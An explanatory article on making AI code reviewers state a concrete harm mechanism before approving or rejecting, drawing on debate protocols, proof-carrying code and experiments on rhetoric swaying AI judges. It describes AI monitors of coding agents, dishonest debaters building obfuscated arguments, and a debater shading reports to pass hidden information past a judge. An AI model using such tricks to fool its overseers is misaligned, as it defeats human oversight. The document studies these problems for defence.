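# Requiring AI reviewers to name a concrete mechanism before judging safety

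## What it means to require a mechanism before a verdict

An AI reviewer is a language model that gives a verdict, such as approve or reject, on code, text, actions or an argument. Requiring a mechanism means that the reviewer must explain specifically how harm would occur, or what prevents it, before it gives a verdict. The rule is meant to keep reassuring or alarming text around an item from changing the verdict when the item itself is unchanged.

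Researchers usually call such a model an "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to be evaluated and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a result, an explanation and feedback. Only the result is obligatory. A mechanism requirement makes the explanation obligatory too, puts it before the result, and narrows what counts as an explanation.

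Of the 42 studies in that survey, 27 used a model to judge generated code, and code review is also the most visible use of AI reviewers. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site by March 2026. More than 12,000 organizations ran it on every pull request, a proposed change that needs approval before it joins the main code. That August, GitHub (2026) extended the full review to changes written by its own coding agent, so both the author and the reviewer can now be AI systems.

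Other reviewers judge actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked its user to approve every file change and command. Anthropic then introduced a classifier that examines each step before it runs (*Auto mode for Claude Code*) and made this the default on most plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). At OpenAI, a model reads each session of the company's internal coding agents after it ends and passes suspicious cases to people, according to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). When a reviewer blocks or permits actions on its own, its errors take effect at once, whereas a person may still catch an error in a case that the monitor has flagged.

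Rhetoric here means text that influences a verdict but has no bearing on whether the verdict is true, such as an author's rank or a confident tone. Controlled experiments show that AI reviewers respond to it.

A mechanism is a specific account of how harm would happen, stating who does what, through which part and with what result. Security specialists have long written such accounts. The CVE Program's *Key Details Phrasing*, guidance for a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, has a template with slots for the type of flaw, the component, the attacker, the impact and the route of attack. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, use a similar standard to grade AI reviewers on 265 real code changes. A finding earns credit only if it explains what triggers the failure, which operation becomes unsafe and which security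 condition breaks.

### One code change, reviewed five ways

Suppose a company's website shows customers their invoices at an address that ends in the invoice number. A developer proposes the following change, in which minus signs mark deleted lines:

```
  40  def show_invoice(user, number):
  41      invoice = find_invoice(number)
- 42      if invoice.owner != user:
- 43          return refuse()
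  44      return page(invoice)
```

The deleted lines checked whether the person requesting the invoice owned it. The developer describes the change as a routine clean-up that removes a redundant check.

The example is invented, but the flaw is common. MITRE's *CWE-639*, an entry in a standard list of software weaknesses, illustrates it with code that displays any invoice whose number the user supplies. CodePath's teaching guide *Insecure Direct Object Reference* also uses an invoice link, and places the flaw in the top-ranked category of the 2025 OWASP list of web vulnerabilities.

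A reviewer that owes nobody an explanation can write:

> Reject.

This happens to be the right answer. Nobody can tell whether the reviewer noticed the missing check or objected to something harmless, and a developer who believes that the check was redundant has nothing to reply to. A bare "Approve" would be just as opaque. With a named mechanism the review becomes:

> I reject this change. Any logged-in customer can read another customer's invoice by changing the number in the URL, because the code no longer checks that the invoice belongs to the person requesting it.

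Now there is something to dispute. The account may still be wrong. Perhaps `find_invoice` searches only among the invoices of whoever is logged in, in which case the deleted check really was redundant and the developer's description was accurate. The reviewer can add the lines it relies on:

> Line 41 fetches the invoice by its number alone, and line 44 returns it.

A reader can find the place in seconds. But "by its number alone" is a statement about how `find_invoice` works, and that function sits in another file. Real flaws have this shape too: one of the cases that Yang and colleagues collected, in the Wasmtime runtime, depends on unchanged code outside the proposed change. A falsifiable claim, one that names an observation which would show it to be wrong, deals with the doubt differently:

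> Ann owns invoice 1001 and Ben owns invoice 1002. If Ann logs in and asks for 1002, the site will show it to her, and if it doesn't, I am wrong.

So far this is only a prediction. Somebody then sends the request to a test copy of the site:

> Ann's request for 1002 returned Ben's invoice. The same request to the version before the change met a refusal.

The request is an exploit, a concrete input that triggers the flaw and causes damage. The recorded run is a witness, which anyone can repeat to see the flaw occur. The comparison with the old version shows that the leak wasn't already there. Yang and colleagues validated most of their cases in a similar way, by replaying one input on the code before the change, after the change and after the later repair. They normally required the failure to appear only in the middle version.

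### Four grades of evidence

*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents must record evidence before they answer. Ordinary software, not the model, grades each entry as open, filled, cited or witnessed. An open entry is empty. A filled entry has prose but no recognized reference to a source. A cited entry points to a file and line that exist. A witnessed entry holds an observation that the software made by running something itself.

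On this scale, the bare verdict names no mechanism, the plain account names one, and the line numbers raise it to cited. The prediction about Ann and Ben stays at cited because an untested prediction is not yet evidence, though it may help the next person. The reviewer can't reach the top grade by writing that it sent the request and saw Ben's invoice, because that grade requires the software to make the run.

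The CVE guidance tells writers who lack the details to put "unspecified impact" or "via unspecified vectors", phrases that look like a mechanism but omit most of its content. That is reasonable in a catalogue that has to list flaws before all the facts are known, but in a review the same phrases would satisfy a carelessly worded requirement to name a mechanism.

The cited grade is easier to overrate. Consider a reviewer that approves the invoice change:

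> Approve. Line 12 of login.py turns away anyone who is not logged in, so invoices stay private.

Even if line 12 does exactly what the reviewer says, the conclusion does not follow, because Ann is logged in. MITRE expects the typical attacker to be an authenticated user of the system. A program that looked up the reference would accept it, because line 12 exists. He, Wang and colleagues state that their citation check does not establish that the prose follows from the cited code.

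Reviewers sometimes find the right location but give the wrong explanation. In 68% of the misses that Yang and colleagues analyzed, the agent had reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but argued for a different mechanism. Scoring by location alone would have counted these misses as successes.

A witness from a single run can justify a rejection, but ordinarily not an approval. If Ben's invoice appears on Ann's screen, that proves the leak. If the site refuses her request, that proves only that this request failed, and another page, such as one that exports invoices as PDF files, might still leak them. A reviewer who approves can usually only point to where the site still enforces ownership and predict that Ann's request will fail. A rule that demands a witness for every rejection but accepts a sentence for every approval therefore makes approval the easier option, regardless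 of what the reviewer has understood.

### Stricter, or better at telling the difference

A reviewer makes a false acceptance when it approves something flawed or unsafe, such as the invoice change, and a false rejection when it rejects something sound, such as the same deletion on a site where `find_invoice` already filters by customer. Which error does more harm depends on the setting. When verdicts serve as rewards for training another model, He, Wang and colleagues argue, a false acceptance creates a reward that the model can learn to exploit, while a false rejection only discards a sample. In an ordinary review queue, a false rejection wastes a developer's time, and after enough of them developers may stop reading the reviews.

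Requiring a mechanism can reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. The table uses invented counts to show a reviewer's results without the requirement and two ways the requirement might change them. In each case, the reviewer sees 100 flawed and 100 sound changes.

| | Flawed, rejected | Flawed, approved (false acceptances) | Sound, approved | Sound, rejected (false rejections) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
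| No requirement | 60 | 40 | 90 | 10 |
| Requirement causes a threshold shift | 90 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Requirement improves discrimination | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |

The second row shows a threshold shift. The reviewer rejects changes more readily, but its discrimination, the ability to tell flawed changes from sound ones, has not improved. It catches 30 more flawed changes and wrongly rejects 30 more sound ones. In the third row discrimination has improved, so the reviewer catches the same 30 additional flawed changes without wrongly rejecting any more sound ones. An experiment that used only flawed changes would show the same gain in both rows, so it could not distinguish a threshold shift from better discrimination.

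Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of the study of human observers, puts numbers on the distinction. Let $H$ be the share of flawed items that the reviewer rejects and $FA$ the share of sound items that it rejects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard estimates, in which $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(z(H) + z(FA))$$

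Here $d'$ measures discrimination and $c$ measures the threshold. A negative $c$ means the reviewer is quick to reject. The first two rows of the table have the same $d'$, 1.53, but $c$ changes from 0.51 to −0.51. In the third row, $d'$ rises to 2.56 and the threshold also moves, to a $c$ of 0. A requirement could change both at once.

The proportion of flawed items also matters, because most changes in a real queue are sound. If 50 of 1,000 are flawed, the threshold shift cuts false acceptances from 20 to 5 but raises false rejections from 95 to 380. Better discrimination achieves the same cut and leaves false rejections at 95. A team that fears a leak most might accept the extra false rejections, but it could perhaps get the same result by telling the reviewer to be stricter, without asking for a mechanism.

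Threshold shifts of this size do occur. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied how much checking an AI assistant claimed to have done, while keeping its recommendation and the evidence the same. As the claims grew more detailed, one AI reviewer's false rejections of correct work rose from 58% to 96%, while detection of planted errors stayed near 100% across the five reviewers tested. Small changes of wording can have a similar effect. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that the order of the answer options, or the mere presence of a sentence about how common each answer was, mainly moved the threshold, with small changes in discrimination that had no consistent direction. The threshold therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and because a mechanism requirement changes the prompt, one should expect some shift by default.

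A steady verdict also doesn't show that a reviewer can tell relevant changes from irrelevant ones. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven AI judges with edits that should have altered their verdict and edits that should not. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but responded to only 31.9% of the relevant ones. A reviewer that ignores the words "routine clean-up" is of no use if it also ignores the deletion of lines 42 and 43.

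### What a requirement can change

If discrimination improves, the most likely reason is that the requirement changes what the reviewer looks at. A reviewer that must explain how Ann gets Ben's invoice has a reason to open the file that contains `find_invoice`, which it might otherwise skip, though it can also guess at an explanation without reading the file.

A requirement can instead change only what the reviewer must write down. The model may reach a verdict from the developer's description and then write an explanation to fit, which makes the review longer and more specific without changing the decision. It can be hard to tell from the review alone whether this has happened. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a product that posts findings on specific lines but doesn't approve or block changes, suggests that customers require a file and line for every claim about behavior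 and not accept inferences from names. According to the documentation, this reduces false positives. It could do so by making the reviewer go back to the code, or by discouraging it from reporting anything that is tedious to cite, which would be a threshold shift.

Naming a mechanism lets someone else verify the finding, even if it doesn't improve the reviewer's judgment. The developer who thought the check redundant can repeat Ann's request and see Ben's invoice, which settles the disagreement. This benefit depends on somebody making the request, or at least reading `find_invoice`. Until then, the mechanism is a confident but unverified claim that may sway the next reviewer that reads it. Some products build in a way to verify findings. Anthropic runs a verification step that compares candidate findings with the code's actual behavior before posting them, and GitHub lets developers mark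 a Copilot comment as incorrect when they close it.

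## The theoretical case for checkable claims and its limits

The case for making a reviewer name a mechanism is that checking a flaw somebody has already named is usually much easier than finding it. A judge who checks the flaw gets the answer from the code itself, so the reviewer's writing skill and apparent confidence matter less. In the invoice example, seeing that two deleted lines expose every customer's invoices takes attention and some experience. Testing this by sending Ann's request takes a minute, and the site's response doesn't depend on who suggested the test.

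Any part of this can fail. Some flaws are easy to suspect but hard to confirm, such as a timing error that corrupts data once a month. The judge may also skip the check or check the wrong thing, as with the approval that cited an accurate but irrelevant line of login.py.

Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, has a standard model of the gap between finding an answer and checking one. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large primes to confirm that they are the factors of a number, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems with quickly checkable proofs can't be solved quickly, but nobody has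 proved it.

### Code that arrives with a proof

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applied the idea to programs from strangers. An operating system might let applications install small filters in its kernel, the most privileged part of the system, to pick out the network packets they need. A faulty filter could crash the whole machine. The system could accept only filters with a trusted author's cryptographic signature, but Necula thought this was weak protection because even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. Proof-carrying code instead requires whoever supplies the program to supply a proof that it is safe, which makes the author's standing irrelevant.

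The machine's owner first publishes a safety policy stating what a program may do and under what conditions, for example which parts of memory it may read. A simple procedure then turns the program's instructions and the policy into a logical formula, the verification condition. If that formula has a proof, the program obeys the policy. The program's supplier finds the proof and attaches it to the program. The owner's machine recomputes the formula from the program it received and checks that the attached proof proves exactly that formula. If it does, the machine can run the program at full speed without further checks.

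Recomputing the formula closes the loophole in the login.py example, because a valid proof of some other statement fails the check. If somebody tampers with the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. The owner has to trust only the policy and the software that applies it, and the core of the proof checker fits in a couple of pages of code. The supplier does the hard work of finding the proof and can take as long as necessary. Necula's hand-written packet filters ran ten times faster than equivalents in an interpreted language that kept filters safe by checking them as they ran.

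The proof establishes only that the program follows the policy. If the policy requires memory safety but has no rule about who owns an invoice, a program that shows Ben's invoice to Ann can still come with a valid proof. Necula also thought that proving safety formulas directly was unlikely to scale to programs of realistic size, and hoped that compilers would one day generate the proofs as they translated the code.

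### Narrowing a dispute to one checkable point

Much of what AI reviewers assess isn't covered by a formal policy, so it requires judgment. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to extend what a limited judge can assess. In a zero-sum game, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting.

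Their clearest example is a dispute about how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. Suppose a debater claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. It must also give a count for each half, so it claims 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Its opponent disputes the second count, so the debater has to split that range and give two more. Wherever it puts the extra prime, one of the counts is false. After at most seven splits, they are arguing about a single number, such as 99, and the judge can settle the dispute by noticing that 99 is 9 times 11, without counting the primes.

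Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the judge needs to read. One debater writes out the result of every elementary step of a computation, and the other points to a step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the pointer, the disputed result and its two inputs. For a computation of $s$ steps, this is about $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or 23 bits for a million steps. The calculation assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the challenger can always find the bad step.

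A dispute in code review could narrow in the same way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one model that submits a large pull request and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The submitter traces the function and defends the result, the reviewer disputes one call to a library, and the submitter cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the production server runs a different version of the library from the one documented. A person can check which version the server runs without understanding the rest of the pull request.

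A lone reviewer that names an exploit makes only the first move in a debate. Irving and colleagues show that one agent offering something for a judge to check corresponds to the complexity class NP, and that debate gets its extra power from the replies. In the invoice example, another agent might reply that `find_invoice` already filters by customer. The theory of debate therefore lends less support to a mechanism requirement when nobody can answer the reviewer. It does give a reason to make reviewers commit to a specific account early. In the proposal's one small experiment, which used images of digits, liars did much better when they could change their story along the way.

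### Why silence proves so little

A change is safe only if every attack on it fails, so one working attack is enough to make it unsafe. It follows, as Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, that observation can show that a system is insecure but cannot show that an arbitrary system is secure.

A bare rejection is just as hard to refute. In the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley points out that nobody can prove you wrong if you call something insecure, since an attack may still turn up later. A reviewer that writes "Reject, this could be dangerous" takes no risk of being proved wrong, unlike one that predicts the result of Ann's request.

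There are exceptions. If a function accepts only finitely many inputs, somebody can test them all, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes, and a formal proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. But most approvals rest on the fact that the reviewer looked and found nothing. How reassuring that is depends on three quantities. Let $p$ be the share of items that are flawed, $r$ the share of flaws that the reviewer finds, and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of sound items in which it reports a flaw. When the reviewer names no flaw, the chance that one remains is

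$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

If 100 of 1,000 changes are flawed, a reviewer that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the sound changes will pass 40 flawed changes and 855 sound ones. A change it passes then has a 4.5% chance of being flawed (40 out of 895), compared with 10% without review. If the reviewer catches 90% of the flawed changes with the same false alarm rate, the chance falls to about 1.2%.

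The false alarm rate matters much less here. Raising it from 5% to 30% while $r$ stays at 60% increases the chance that an approved change is flawed only from 4.5% to 6.0%. This is a problem for a requirement that mainly makes reviewers drop suspicions they can't demonstrate. If it cut false alarms from 5% to 1% but also cut the share of flaws found from 60% to 40%, that chance would rise from 4.5% to 6.3%, even though the reviews would look more precise.

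The share of flaws found is also an average over different kinds of flaw. An author who knows the reviewer's habits can choose a kind it rarely notices. If the reviewer catches 10% of those, a review that reports no flaw reduces the chance of one only from 10% to 9.5%.

At the 60% detection rate, the same reviewer reports flaws in 105 changes, of which 60 are flawed and 45 are sound. Running the exploits it names can largely separate the flawed changes from the sound ones. The reviewer names no exploit to run for the other 895 changes.

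### Who owes the mechanism

A rule that requires a mechanism must also specify what happens when the reviewer can't name one. Suppose the reviewer in the last example can sometimes explain what blocks an attack, for instance that `find_invoice` returns only the logged-in customer's invoices. It does this correctly for 700 of the 900 sound changes, but also writes a convincing, wrong explanation for 10 of the 100 flawed ones. For 30 flawed changes and 155 sound ones, it can name neither an exploit nor a safeguard. These invented counts show how the choice of rule affects which errors the reviewer makes.

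| Who must name a mechanism | False acceptances | False rejections | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer who rejects | 40 | 45 | 0 |
| The reviewer who approves | 10 | 200 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 45 | 185 |

If only rejections need a mechanism, every change passes unless the reviewer can say how it would do harm. This spares developers from vague objections but favors false acceptances, because a flaw the reviewer senses but can't describe gets through. The opposite rule, of which proof-carrying code is the extreme form, requires a mechanism only for approvals, so a change waits until the reviewer can say what makes it safe. This favors false rejections, since many sound changes are safe for reasons that are tedious to spell out.

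Requiring a mechanism for both verdicts improves on the other two rows only because the undecided changes go to a person. If nobody is available, the 185 changes get the default verdict, which reproduces one of the other rows. Irving and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with debaters that don't know the answer. They would reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if it can also show that its ignorance is justified, because otherwise it could avoid every hard question by claiming not to know. Similarly, a reviewer could avoid all errors by referring every change to a person, but it would then save no work.

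A reviewer that gives approval can explain only what stops the attacks it thought of. It also has an incentive to choose attacks that are easy to rule out, such as one by a visitor who isn't logged in. Proof-carrying code avoids this because the machine's owner, not the code's supplier, decides in advance what the proof must establish. An organization could similarly list the attacks that every approval must address, although the quality of the list would depend on who wrote it.

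### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate, like the formula's reassuring case, needs a competent critic who usually finds a flaw when there is one. But Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument in which neither side could locate the error, though both knew the argument was wrong. They named this the obfuscated arguments problem.

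Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number of more than 600 digits that is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factors other than itself, and supports this by picking some number X and claiming that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can run a quick test to show that the number is not prime, so at least one of these claims must be false. But reliably knowing which one to attack would amount to factoring the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. The honest debater can therefore say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the quick test works.

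Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might learn to distrust this trick. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, and Barnes and Christiano describe a general method for making such arguments. The debater chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue that the claim implies their answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false premises that they can support almost anything.

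A long honest argument and an obfuscated one look nearly the same to a judge, because every step in the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step in the obfuscated one. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 100 at random has a one in ten chance of finding the error. A judge who could check all 1,000 wouldn't need a debate. The critic's failure to point to a flaw is evidence that the argument is sound only if the critic would probably have found a flaw had there been one. In the formula, $r$ is the probability that the critic finds an existing flaw, and here it is close to zero.

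In code review, the equivalent is a huge, tangled change that almost certainly contains a bug that neither the author nor the reviewer can locate. If only rejections need a mechanism, the change passes, and the author benefits from having made it tangled. A strict mechanism rule also disregards justified expert confidence. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write down, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

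Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, had proposed one solution. In their protocols, the honest side needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. But the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form that a person could check. For a pull request, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version that a person can check may be far too long to produce, even when the model's own route to the answer is short.

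### Scoring the critic on its estimates

The prover-estimator protocol of 2025 does not require the critic to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover then disputes one of these estimates as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim, which the prover breaks down further. At the lowest level, a person judges directly. The prover gains when it is right about the direction of an error and loses when it is wrong, and the stakes grow at each level.

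Suppose the prover has an obfuscated argument with one false subclaim among ten and doesn't know which one it is. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1, and if the prover obfuscates again at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore has very little to gain. An honest prover that knows all the answers does better. If the estimator gives a wrong probability, it must eventually either contradict itself or be checked against the human judge's verdict, and the prover then gains more than it had lost.

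The prover loses when neither side can find a flaw, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants approval, and the protocol errs towards rejection. In the pull request example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would have the author supply enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if the estimator doubts each test on its own.

The guarantee holds only if the honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly. The two models must also be of similar strength, because in the proof the estimator can use only a limited multiple of the prover's computation, and that multiple grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level. Finally, the result holds only on average over many questions. Training on these rewards pushes the prover towards correct answers, but the judge may still get a particular case wrong.

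The most restrictive condition is stability. A breakdown is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ when each subclaim's answer may be wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. When $\rho$ is small, small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The original paper defined stability incorrectly, which broke its main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects the error. The protocol needs stability only to accept true claims, since it resists false ones either way. If the prover can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, it loses.

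*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction to averages and works out the penalty for instability. In its protocol, the prover declares each subclaim true or false. The critic can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to single errors. Otherwise, the critic draws a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

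They illustrate this with the claim that most published papers support some method. If the prover says two thirds do and the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be misreported, so checking a random paper from the supposed supporters exposes a lie at least one time in four, and $\rho$ is 4. But if the prover says 50 out of 99 do, a single misreported paper could reverse the result, and the critic would have to check all 50.

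With $d$ levels, the chance that one run catches a false claim is at least $1/\rho^d$. For three levels and $\rho = 4$, that is at least 1 in 64, so a few hundred runs will almost certainly expose the error. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only question the human judge and has no other information about how the judge decides.

The worst case is a conclusion that requires every part to hold, where $\rho$ equals the number of parts. Security approvals often have this form. For example, "No page on the site shows one customer's invoice to another customer" is true only if every page enforces ownership. With three levels of such claims and 99 parts at each level, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie falls to about one in 970,000. The best available reply to obfuscated arguments is therefore weakest for approvals, the verdicts a security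 reviewer most needs to justify.

Engineers can sometimes change a claim into one that is easier to check. If every page must fetch invoices through `find_invoice`, which filters by customer, the reviewer can concentrate on that function, and ordinary software may be able to confirm that no page bypasses it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labor, with machine-checked proofs for claims that depend on every detail and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

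### Unknown harms and scattered flaws

Sometimes nobody can name the relevant mechanism in advance. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel, proved mathematically that it has certain security properties. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity* (2024) recounts that one of those properties failed in practice five years later because of Spectre, an attack that exploits the way processors guess which instructions to run next. Before then, even a reviewer's best available explanation of how seL4 kept one program's data from another would have been wrong. The paper also describes bugs in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, that came from a gap in the specification and an invalid axiom, so in both systems the remaining risk lay in the proofs' assumptions.

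For harms that nobody has thought of, $r$ is zero, and it makes no difference who has to name the mechanism, unless reviewers reject everything. A written mechanism may still help afterwards. If an approval records that it relies on the processor keeping programs apart, someone can find that approval when the assumption fails, which a bare "Approve" would not allow.

Other flaws are not in any one part of an argument. A debate follows one line of argument, but Irving and colleagues note that many judgments depend on weighing several. They suggest that one debater summarize the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works when the considerations simply add up, but may not otherwise. They also describe arguments in which each step is plausible but the whole is extremely unlikely. For example, no single toss in a run of twenty heads is suspicious, but the chance of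 the whole run is about one in a million.

Suppose an AI agent makes twenty close decisions while configuring a server, and each is defensible but gives the agent more access. A reviewer that must cite the line that causes the harm has nothing to cite. It needs to be allowed to name the pattern instead, with a count that somebody can verify. Irving and colleagues expect that an honest debater could sometimes expose such a sequence by pointing to a quantity that changes implausibly, but they doubt that such a quantity always exists.

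Small biases can also accumulate even when the verdict is right. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied a protocol in which a debater reports a probability in every round, and the judge upholds an objection only if the report is off by at least a fixed margin. A debater can shade each report within that margin and still win. The shading can convey information about something unrelated, and its total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checkable claims therefore reduce the speaker's influence on the judge without removing it, since the speaker still chooses what to present and how. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent compare reports across several rounds to detect a persistent bias even when each report passes.

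Barnes and Christiano found a simpler version of this problem in their debates between people, where every claim could be true and the overall impression still false. They responded by letting debaters also dispute whether the statements in a round support the answer. The approval that cited login.py would fail that test.

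## Experiments on what sways AI reviewers

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much rhetoric can change a verdict on code by giving eight language models the same functions repeatedly and varying only the words that introduced them.

They varied three kinds of context, each in two wordings with a reassuring and an alarming version:

- **Reputation.** The author was either a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's well-known vulnerability research team, or a newly hired junior developer. The other wording concerned efficiency, not security. It contrasted a long-time contributor known for fast code with a newcomer whose previous contribution had been too slow to accept.
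- **Framing.** The prompt mentioned either the benefit of clearing safe code without delay or the damage a missed vulnerability could do. The other wording asked the model either to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify violations of them.
- **Anchoring.** The model learned that an automated analysis had marked the function safe or vulnerable, or that the function had passed or failed the checks before merging.

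The test set contained 435 flawed C and C++ functions, each with a sound counterpart, along with 1,242 flawed Java functions and 970 flawed Python functions. Only the C and C++ results can show false alarms, because the Java and Python portions contain no sound code.

All eight models responded to the context, and the pattern was similar in all three languages. Shahriar and colleagues measured susceptibility as the difference in detection rate between the reassuring and alarming versions, divided by the detection rate under a neutral prompt. Susceptibility averaged 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for anchoring and 18.4% for reputation. Dividing by the neutral rate makes models with low detection rates look more susceptible. DeepSeek V3.1 found only 33% of the flawed C and C++ functions under the neutral prompt, so a 17-point difference gives it a susceptibility of about 52%.

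Reassurance often had more effect than alarm. A sentence about keeping development running smoothly cut detection by 25 points on average compared with the neutral prompt, while a warning about security breaches left it almost unchanged. For four of the five open models, the security engineer's name lowered detection by 7 to 17 points, while the junior developer's name raised it by at most 7. The wording of the task was an exception, since asking the model to look for violations raised detection by 16 points, while asking it to verify compliance lowered detection by less than 4.

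### Models that react the opposite way

The five open models were about six times as susceptible to reputation as the three commercial ones (GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The gap was smaller for anchoring (2.4 times) and framing (1.7 times). Every model found more flaws under the alarming framing, but some reacted to reputation or anchoring in the opposite direction.

GPT 5.2 found more flaws when the code was attributed to the security engineer, flagging 23 flawed functions only under the engineer's name and 5 only under the junior developer's. Its detection rate was 9 points lower than under the neutral prompt when the prompt included a claim that an analysis had marked the code vulnerable. Mistral Small 3 also found fewer flaws after an explicit "vulnerable" verdict than after a "safe" one, but it found more when the prompt included a claim that the code had failed its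 checks.

An average can hide such reactions. With the security wording, Claude's detection rate differed by less than one point between the two authors, but Claude flagged 12 flawed functions only when they were attributed to the junior developer and 15 only when they were attributed to the engineer. Nobody has explained why some models react in reverse, and an organization can't correct for reputation with a fixed adjustment if the direction depends on the model and the exact wording.

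### Detections and false alarms moved together

When the context made a model flag more flawed functions, the model also flagged more sound ones. These are some of Shahriar and colleagues' results for C and C++, with the reassuring version first.

| Reviewer | Change in context | Flawed functions flagged | Sound functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | Author of efficient code → author of inefficient code | 39% → 85% | 35% → 80% |
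| Mistral Small 3 | Security engineer → junior developer | 64% → 88% | 64% → 89% |
| GPT 5.2 | Benefit of clearing safe code → cost of a missed flaw | 69% → 91% | 67% → 89% |
| GPT 5.2 | Marked safe → marked vulnerable | 90% → 81% | 89% → 78% |

Across all 48 combinations of model, context and wording, a regression of the change in false alarms on the change in detections had a slope of 0.994 (95% confidence interval 0.916 to 1.073). For each extra percentage point of flawed functions that a model flagged after a change in context, it also flagged about one more point of the sound ones, which is the pattern expected from a threshold shift. For LLaMA 3.3 in the first row, the threshold $c$, calculated with the formulas given earlier, is 0.32 for the efficient author and −0.94 for the inefficient one. Discrimination, $d'$, rises only from 0.11 to 0.21, both close to zero.

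Compared with the neutral prompt, 14 of the 48 combinations raised detections more than they raised false alarms, but never by more than four points. None of the 14 involved a commercial model.

These low values of $d'$ limit what we can conclude from the slope. With the neutral prompt, Claude flagged 73% of the flawed functions and 63% of the sound ones, and LLaMA 4 flagged about 91% of each. If a reviewer can barely tell the two apart, any change in its threshold must move both rates by nearly the same amount. The experiment is good evidence that alarming context didn't make the models more perceptive, but weaker evidence about whether reassuring context would harm a reviewer that could already tell flawed functions from sound ones. The models also saw each function in isolation, so they couldn't open other files to settle a doubt, as a reviewer of the invoice change could.

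A reviewer might reasonably lower its threshold for rejecting junior developers' code if they really do write more flawed code. Shahriar and colleagues reply that closer inspection of sound code would find nothing, so false alarms shouldn't rise. That counts against the idea that the models inspected the code more closely, but a reviewer that only adjusted for the odds of a flaw would also raise more false alarms. The reaction to an author's record on efficiency is harder to defend. In practice, whoever submits the code may also write the description that accompanies it.

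### Flaws that need reasoning

The context had more influence on flaws that take some reasoning to find. Two of the researchers sorted the 14 most common types of flaw into those that require a reviewer to follow values or the program's state, such as division by zero, and those with a recognizable pattern, such as releasing the same memory twice. They agreed on 13 and settled the last by discussion.

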